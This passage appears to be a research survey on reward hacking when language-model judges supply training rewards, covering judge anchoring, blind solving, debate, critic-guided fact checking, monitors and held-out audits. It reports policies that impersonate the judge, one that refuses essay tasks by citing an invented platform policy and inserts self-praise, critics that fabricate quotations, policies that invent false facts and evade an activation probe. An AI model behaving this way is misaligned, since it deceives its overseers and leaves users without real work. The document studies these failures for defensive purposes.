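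Zhou tried four grading procedures on GSM8K answers from the Qwen3-4B policy that had trained on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B was also the judge each time:

| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the policy's answer | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Scores it after an instruction to solve the problem and reject if unsure | 71.9% | 128 |
| Writes its own answer with the policy's answer in view, and accepts only a match | 1.2% | 128 |
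| Solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and accepts only a match | 1.0% | 1,319 |

In the second procedure, the judge's score doesn't have to follow from a solution. In the third, which Zhou calls committing first, the judge must write down an answer before it compares anything. The 1.2% false-positive rate amounts to about one answer, because the sample had only around 90 wrong ones. But blind solving, the fourth procedure, had almost the same false-positive rate on the full test set while accepting 97% of the correct answers. Committing first also lowered the false-positive rate to 3.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, which had accepted correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones.

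Zhou concludes that a visible answer anchors the judge, and that having the judge commit to its own answer first prevents this. Extra room to calculate may also have helped. The ordinary grading prompt limited the judge to 256 tokens and asked for the score first, so the judge could give a verdict before doing any arithmetic.

Zhou then used blind solving as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas training on ordinary scoring had ended with a false-positive rate of 89% on the same 128 questions. The new reward prevented the false approval but left the policy's accuracy at arithmetic about the same.

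The result also held for a Gemma-3-12B policy with Qwen3-4B as the blind solver. In all three runs, Qwen accepted about 0.5% of the wrong answers. It accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers from two of the exploited Gemma runs when it scored them directly, but only one or two of the same 196 answers when it solved the problems first.

In the Qwen experiment, the policy and the judge were the same model, which should be the worst case for shared errors. But Zhou had restricted the policy's reasoning and left the judge free to work through the problems, so most of the policy's errors came from a restriction that the judge did not have. More reasoning would not correct a false belief that both models had learned from the same text.

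### How the judge's own errors limit its false positives

Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer x to a question whose correct answer is g, and the judge's own answer is s. The judge accepts only if s equals x. Since x is wrong, s must then be wrong too, so the judge can accept a wrong answer only on a question that it also gets wrong:

false-positive rate = P(s = x, given that x is wrong) ≤ P(s ≠ g, given that x is wrong)

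The right-hand side is the judge's error rate on the questions that the policy gets wrong. The false-positive rate is usually lower, because two wrong answers need not match:

false-positive rate = judge's error rate on those questions × share of these joint errors where the answers match

Zhou sets the limit at 7%, based on the judge's overall accuracy of 93%. Strictly, the calculation should use the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy missed. But the policy missed about 80% of all questions, so even if all the judge's errors were on those, the limit would be only about 9%. The measured rate was close to 1%, since two models that both fail an arithmetic problem often give different answers.

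The inequality holds even if the policy's answer influences the judge's, but the judge's error rate when working alone is then the wrong figure to use. Zhou uses this to test for anchoring. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers but would get only 7% of the questions wrong by itself, so it cannot have been comparing those answers with an independent solution.

Overall accuracy is a much poorer guide when the policy is usually right and the two models share false beliefs. Take 1,000 invented questions, of which the policy gets 100 wrong and the judge 70:

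| | Policy right | Policy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 870 | 60 | 930 |
| Judge wrong, same answer as the policy | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Judge wrong, different answer | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judge is 93% accurate overall, but on 40 of the 100 questions that the policy gets wrong, it reaches the same wrong answer as the policy and accepts it. Its false-positive rate is therefore 40%, not 7% or less. This is consistent with the rule, because the judge is right on only 60 of those 100 questions. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the judge accepts 910 answers and the policy gets 900 right, so the judge-truth gap is only one percentage point.

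Zhou tested the remedy only on mathematics and code, and acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection. Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data show frequent shared mistakes, which suggests that factual errors may coincide more often than arithmetic ones.

Requiring the policy's answer to match the judge's own could make a shared false belief more harmful. For example, a policy might sometimes repeat the legend that Napoleon was unusually short and sometimes give his true height. A judge that accepts both answers rewards them equally, so GRPO doesn't favor either. If the judge must first write its own answer and writes the legend, it will reject the truth, and GRPO will push the policy towards the legend. This follows from the matching rule, but nobody has tested it in training.

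The rule also penalises a policy for knowing more than its judge. If the policy can answer 77% of the questions and the judge only 67%, the judge will reject the correct answer to at least 10 of every 100 questions.

### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Programs rarely match word for word, so for code, Zhou had the judge write its own solution and then score the policy's program. Because no match is required, the limit on false positives no longer applies. The table shows how many percentage points the judge's approval exceeded the true success rate by after the judge chose the best of 16 programs. In the last column, the judge had to write a complete, runnable program.

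| Qwen3 judge | Ordinary scoring | After its own solution | After its own runnable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| 4B | not reported | 30.8 | not reported |
| 8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| 14B | not reported | 22.5 | 19.7 |

The 8B judge improved, but the 1.7B judge got worse because it was comparing answers with its own solutions, most of which were wrong.

On obscure facts, even a large judge may be unable to work out the answer, as the 1.7B model was. If the judge requires a match, it will reject most answers, true or invented, because its own guess will seldom agree with the policy's. A policy that can get some reward for saying "I don't know" would then learn to say it, as Yue and Vance's policies did under strict judges.

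### Is longer reasoning enough?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges that reason at length before scoring a response but don't have to commit to an answer. The tasks were general user requests, such as requests for essays, and had no answer key, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the "gold-standard" judge. The team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The team then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

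Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning first eventually earned nearly full marks from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge only delayed this. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored highly with both those judges and gpt-oss-120b, but this may not mean the problem was solved.

The most successful policy model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, stopped doing the tasks. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and cited a made-up platform policy against writing essays. It then wrote a line suggesting that the response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected used this strategy. It kept fooling the gold-standard judge even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to describe the trick.

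The same outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's outputs about 90% of the time, which placed the 8-billion-parameter policy above Gemini 2.5. The other two policies did worse there. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether the trick would work on another developer's judge.

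Policies trained against judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning scored higher with gpt-oss-120b than policies trained against judges that wrote 200 or 43. The source of the reasoning also mattered. On ordinary responses, a 4-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason without imitating gpt-oss-120b agreed with it almost as well as one that had imitated it (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet policies trained against the non-imitating judges did not score well with gpt-oss-120b. Imitation may have passed on some of gpt-oss-120b's blind spots, so that responses that fooled the imitating judges also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

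These experiments did not measure factual accuracy, but they show that a judge can be manipulated by the text it reads even when it reasons at length. Blind solving avoids this because the judge doesn't see the response while it works. A judge that commits to its own answer first does see the response, so a policy might learn to influence that answer. Of the two methods, Zhou used only blind solving as a training reward, and tested committing first on finished answers.

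### A critic that argues with the policy

Many questions have no single correct answer for a judge to compare the policy's answer with, but a second model can still look for mistakes. In debate, a critic model argues against the policy's answer, and the judge decides which model is right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts when no model is being trained against the judge. The judges assessed stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic cut the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with letting the policy defend its answer unopposed. The judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable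 difference.

In the other two pairings, the critic did not help. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked claims less often once it had the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says before using debate. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

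Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind made debate part of training, using the Gemini models and competition mathematics described earlier. One policy learned both roles:

1. The policy writes a solution, with its private reasoning hidden.
2. The same policy, under a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The weaker, frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
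4. The solution earns the share of votes in its favour, and the critique earns the rest. With six votes for the solution, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with an answer key. Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy the policy lost by training on a judge's verdicts instead of an answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which may matter more in practice than the higher peak.

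Without a critic, the policy learned to add text that impersonated the judge or an approving opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The policy did not learn to do this when trained with a critic, though it still took unjustified shortcuts.

The comparison has weaknesses. Debate ran at a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solutions, so slower learning may explain some of the stability. The answer-key figure comes from one run. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point improvement by treating several answers to the same question as independent.

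### How critics exploit the judge

A critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The word limit stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The team thinks debate training without such restrictions will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge. They report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the policy's accuracy rose while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

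Telling the critic to be honest did not work for long either. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But training rewarded the critic only for votes against the solution, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the policy had misread the question, and the judge often accepted both. When the team let the policy reply, accuracy with the weakened judge rose nearly to that of the ordinary debate with the standard judge.

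Another experiment shows that recognising an error isn't enough to convince the judge of it. The researchers used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

This could be a serious problem for factual claims. In mathematics, a critic can point to a faulty step, and the judge can redo the calculation. If the policy claims that the botanist wintered in Trieste and the critic says she never left Vienna, a judge without evidence can't check either claim. An invented objection may then persuade the judge as easily as a true one. Kenton and colleagues allowed no search or other tools, and they have not tested debate on questions without a verifiable answer.

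### A critic that chooses what to check

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a critic pick out suspicious claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The critic earns a reward only if the claim it chose turns out to be false, so it doesn't have to persuade a judge.

For each of 120 people, the policy wrote ten short biographies. The critic, which started as a copy of the same model, proposed four suspect claims per biography and named the sentence that contained each one. The system first confirmed that the claim appeared in that sentence, so the critic could not be rewarded for inventing an error. FactScore, an existing retrieval-based verifier, then checked the claim against Wikipedia. DPO trained the policy to prefer biographies that passed these checks and trained the critic to prefer claims that proved false.

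The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 50 new people, with eight sentences per biography. FactTune-FS, an earlier method, checks every claim, and ArmoRM is a reward model that rates the whole text without looking anything up.

| Training method | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
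| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC matched or slightly exceeded the precision of exhaustive checking with less than a fifth of the checks. The saving grows with the length of the text because the critic picks four claims however many there are. The policy's biographies had more correct claims than before, so it did not gain precision by leaving facts out. On articles about medical conditions, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached 95.5% precision, compared with 94.5% under exhaustive checking and 90.9% before training.

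However, FactScore supplied both the training verdicts and the final scores, so these results would not show whether the policy had learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes.

The method depends on both training the critic and using FactScore's verdicts. When Wu and colleagues replaced those verdicts with random ones, the precision of the 4-billion-parameter policy fell slightly below that of the untrained model. When they kept the original critic fixed, precision rose to 82.5%, about the same as with a trained critic (81.7%). But the policy reached that precision by writing less, and it made 17.8 correct claims per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the trained critic.

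The policy had learned to avoid what the untrained critic looked for. By the end, about 81% of the claims this critic flagged passed the check. The biographies' overall precision was 82.5%, so the critic's choices were hardly better than random selection. The trained critic kept finding errors, and only about 60% of the claims it flagged passed.

### What outside evidence adds

Blind solving could in principle check a biography claim by claim. A program would turn the statement about Trieste into the question "Where did she spend the winter of 1871?", and the judge would answer before seeing the claim. A judge relying on memory would reject most obscure details, true or false, so the policy would learn to omit them. Zhou leaves open-ended text to future work and suggests that the judge might commit to a grading rubric or executable tests instead.

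A search gives the judge information that its memory lacks. That information can confirm a true claim the judge would not have recalled, or contradict a falsehood that both models believe. Evidence could also make debate more useful for factual questions. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not see. A critic with search access could similarly quote a source, giving the judge something to check besides the critic's word.

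In programming, running the code plays a similar role. Wu and colleagues' critic proposed an input likely to break the policy's program, and the system compared the program's output with a reference solution's. The policy and the model that wrote the reference solutions both came from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. Training raised the average score from 55.1 to 56.6 with these solutions and to 56.5 with GPT-4o's. Using a related model did no visible harm, probably because the team kept only reference solutions that passed existing tests.

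Evidence can correct a shared false belief only if the system looks it up. Wu and colleagues' prompt tells the critic to find errors using its "existing knowledge", and if that knowledge includes the legend about Napoleon, the critic has no obvious reason to flag it. Training may partly solve this, because the critic can learn which kinds of claim tend to fail even when it lacks the facts. Checking every claim would catch the legend regardless of the critic's knowledge, provided that the sources contradict it. An option that needs fewer checks, which the team did not test, would be to check some random claims in addition to those the critic flags. Four random picks from a biography with 27 claims would include any given claim about 15% of the time.

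## Held-out verifiers and audits

A developer cannot tell from the reward whether a judge, panel or critic works, because an exploit and a real improvement both raise the reward. To tell them apart, the developer needs a held-out verifier, a check on correctness that is never used as a reward. If the judge's approval rises during training and the held-out verifier's does not, the policy has probably learned to exploit the judge. If both rise, the policy may have become more accurate, or its wrong answers may now pass both checks.

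Suppose training changes the policy's accuracy from a to a′ and the held-out verifier's false-positive rate from f to f′, while its false-negative rate stays at m. Then:

change in held-out acceptance = (a′ − a)(1 − m − f) + (1 − a′)(f′ − f)

If a verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, its acceptance rate rises by only half of any real gain in accuracy, so a flat result doesn't rule out a small improvement. The acceptance rate can also rise without any gain in accuracy if the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong answers. When Zhou's policy trained on its own verdicts, the false-positive rate of Qwen3-14B, a verifier not used in training, rose from 57% to 77%. About 80% of the answers were wrong, so this alone would have raised Qwen3-14B's acceptance rate by 16 points.

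### Ranking the checks

Scoring unseen questions with the training judge is no safeguard. Zhou's test questions were all new to the policy, and the judge's approval still rose without any gain in accuracy. A habit that fools the judge works on new questions too, so the check itself has to be independent. The options below run from least to most independent:

| Held-out check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
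|---|---|---|
| Another model of the judge's family | Errors peculiar to one model | Falsehoods and preferences that the family shares |
| A model of another family | Errors peculiar to one developer's models | Widespread false beliefs, and wrong answers that look right to most models |
| A model with retrieval | False beliefs that the documents contradict | Claims that the documents don't cover, and passages that the model misreads |
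| An answer key | Nearly any wrong answer to its questions | Anything outside the key, and errors in the key |
| Human fact-checkers with sources and time | Errors in claims that no key covers | Errors that people overlook or cannot settle |

No experiment compares all five, so the order is based mainly on what each check has in common with the judge. A judge from a different model family may be less independent than a developer would hope. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a policy on coding problems with a Qwen3 judge that penalised cheating. In three runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges from other developers that were not used in training (DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models) fell by 30–34%, although the confidence intervals were wide.

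An independent check can still be inaccurate. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based programs for comparing answers with a key almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but recognise only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions, so they would understate accuracy on those questions. Human checkers also disagree, and the two members of Amatya's team who checked VeriScore's claims by hand agreed on 78% of them.

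### A panel that never supplied the reward

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a held-out panel of judges to track exploitation during training. At Scale AI, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met. For each subject, the judge was GPT-4o-mini in one run and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in the other. The team used the panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, only for evaluation.

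Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

| Subject | Judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
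| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise is more informative than the starting level, because a judge's random mistakes also appear among new credits. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine. Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, support the panel's verdict. Under the weak judge, the medical policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, it stayed close to its peak.

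Requiring all three panel members to reject a credit makes the rate conservative. One panel member, GPT-5.4, comes from OpenAI, as do both training judges, so the rate leaves out any mistake that GPT-5.4 shares with them. However, the panel is not clearly better than the stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b. Against labels from medical and science experts, gpt-oss-120b and each panel member scored about 80 out of 100, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. When gpt-oss-120b and the panel disagree, either could be wrong.

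Mahmoud's team also tested whether the rubrics were at fault by having the panel compare answers both with and without using them. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when it applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Its ratings for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 out of 7, while those for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00.

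The rubric weights are a likely explanation. Across 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 3.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify correctness. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length and contained more incorrect claims. An audit using the same rubric would have missed the decline even with fully independent judges, so auditors of factuality need to check directly whether the claims are true. The team trained each version only once, and the verdicts without a rubric also come from models.

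### Biases planted to test detection

Held-out verdicts are expensive, so a developer may also look for exploitation in the training logs. Testing such a detector takes runs in which the exploit and its starting point are known. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called CHERRL to produce them. It adds a known bias to an ordinary rubric score:

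reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health. The policy exploited the feature in six of the eight runs. The team counted exploitation as starting once the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers had both passed a threshold. Exploitation started between step 68, for blessings in health answers, and step 478, for self-praise in the instruction tasks. In both sets of tasks, features that initially appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones spread earlier.

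The detectors saw the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the bonus. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six exploits. An agent that compared early answers with late ones and then narrowed the interval between them found all six. Its estimates of when the exploits began were off by 4 to 7 steps in four runs, 16 in another and 82 in the last. General coding agents also found all six but dated them less accurately.

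These exploits were easier to find than false beliefs would be, because an invented date may not leave a visible trace the way a repeated blessing does. The main comparison also included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

CHERRL also shows how a held-out benchmark can miss an exploit. After training on the instruction tasks with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored higher with the bonus (10.5) than without it (8.5). The team suspects that such exploits match the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge.

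### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

A developer who can detect exploits might penalise the flagged answers or discard them from training. Wong and colleagues tested both. Their claim-verification setting had Qwen3-4B write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. One Gemini model extracted the claims and another checked them against the subject's Wikipedia article:

reward = share of claims supported + 2 × min(claims / 15, 1) + quality − penalty for simplistic prose

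The loophole was the factor of 2, which made extra claims profitable even when they were false. The table shows averages over ten runs, except for the single evaluation before training:

| Training | Detail, min(claims / 15, 1) | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Detail counted once | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Detail counted twice | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Same, with a basic judge's penalties | 0.93 | 0.09 |
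| Same, with an improved judge's penalties | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Same, with a basic probe's penalties | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Same, with an improved probe, flagged answers discarded | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Doubling the weight on detail raised the number of unsupported claims from three or four per biography to about thirteen, by a rough calculation from these averages. Some of these claims may have been true, since the verifier saw only the beginning of each Wikipedia article, but the team also found plausible sentences with false dates, names and places. The policy therefore learned to invent claims even though its reward included fact-checking. The reward weights caused this more than the verifier did, since its verdicts matched human ones 88.5% of the time in a small sample.

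Penalties worked with the combination of a more capable judge model, a lower threshold for flagging answers, and a training set that contained easier subjects. The team tried discarding biographies only with the probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and discarding did slightly worse than penalising. In the coding setting, discarding with the probe prevented the policy from shifting its activations to evade detection, but the policy still exploited weaknesses that the probe had from the start. Discarding with judges did not help in the coding setting.

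Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also increased the pressure on the policy to evade the monitor. Discarding flagged answers applies less pressure, because a discarded answer contributes nothing to the update, whereas a penalised one moves the policy away from similar answers. Under either method, exploits that the monitor misses are still rewarded.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its usefulness. In the coding setting, simulated monitors that were right 70% of the time and wrong at random did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, probably because the policy could not learn to trigger random errors. A monitor whose flags affect training is no longer a held-out verifier, so the developer needs a separate check of whether the monitor worked.

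### An audit in order

The following audit for a factuality reward combines these methods with results from earlier experiments. No team has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Before training, measure the judge's errors by kind of question.** People or an answer key mark the untrained policy's own answers, and the developer records how often the judge accepts wrong ones and rejects correct ones. The marked answers also show which patterns have the highest exposure. Difficulty should be one of the divisions. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest.
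2. **During training, track the judge-truth gap on a hidden sample.** The judge and the held-out verifier score the policy's answers to the same unseen questions at every checkpoint. The developer also reads the newly accepted answers and compares them with early ones. The held-out verifier needs fresh human labels from time to time, because its error rates change with the answers. The verifier that Gupta and Joshi cite, for example, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.
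3. **After training, break down errors and refusals by kind.** An average can hide a lost category, such as the capitals of former states. Precision also needs the number of claims and refusals beside it. In Amatya's comparison, a method called FLAME raised accuracy on the SimpleQA questions that the policy attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%. The policy had declined more questions, and its accuracy on all of them went from 3.4% to 3.2%.
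4. **Reword the answers and have the judge score them again.** If the claims are the same and the score drops, the wording was earning part of the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared after rephrasing. As in Su's reformatting test, the model that rewrites the answers may also correct them, so somebody has to confirm that the claims have not changed.

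### How many answers to check

If a share p of the policy's answers is correct, the standard error of an estimate from n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 20% accuracy, this gives:

| Answers checked | Standard error | 95% margin | Time at one minute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.035 | ±6.9 points | 2 hours |
| 500 | 0.018 | ±3.5 points | 8 hours |
| 1,319 | 0.011 | ±2.2 points | 22 hours |

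With 128 answers, a gain of three percentage points is indistinguishable from chance. Using the same questions before and after training helps, because only answers that change between right and wrong add noise. If 10% of 1,319 answers change, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for two separate samples.

A false-positive rate is harder to estimate for an accurate policy because only wrong answers count towards it. Among 128 answers, about 102 are wrong at 20% accuracy, but only about 13 are wrong at 90%. With 13 wrong answers, an estimated rate of 50% has a standard error of 14 points. Small categories need their own samples for the same reason. If the judge rejects all 30 wrong answers of one kind, its true false-positive rate on that kind could still be almost 10%. Long answers, such as biographies, need more caution because claims in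 the same answer are often right or wrong together and so don't count as separate observations.

### When the audit chooses the run

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a policy, all with a true accuracy of 20%, and keeps the one with the best audit result. If the sampling errors are independent, an audit of 128 answers will overstate the winner's accuracy by about 5.4 points through luck alone, and an audit of 1,319 answers will overstate it by about 1.7 points. Checking the winner on new questions removes this error.

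Choosing between training runs by their audit results favors runs whose wrong answers happen to fool the audit's verifier, even if the audit uses new questions. This is best-of-N selection with whole policies as the candidates, so the audit becomes a training target. It is a weak one, because a choice among ten runs conveys at most log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of information, while the judge scores thousands of answers in a single run. The pressure grows if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the audit gives a good result. This is an inference from how selection works, and none of these experiments measured the effect.

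Selecting checkpoints by a held-out check can still be better than selecting them by the reward. In all four of Mahmoud's main runs, the judge's reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, even where the panel's score had already peaked. Across three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, the checkpoint with the highest judge's reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 points lower with the panel than the panel's best checkpoint.

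The team also found a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest drop lost at most 0.13 points. However, because the signal depends on the rubric, it cannot reveal that the rubric neglects factual accuracy. A developer can use such a signal to choose a checkpoint, then measure that checkpoint's accuracy on a set of human-checked answers held back until then.
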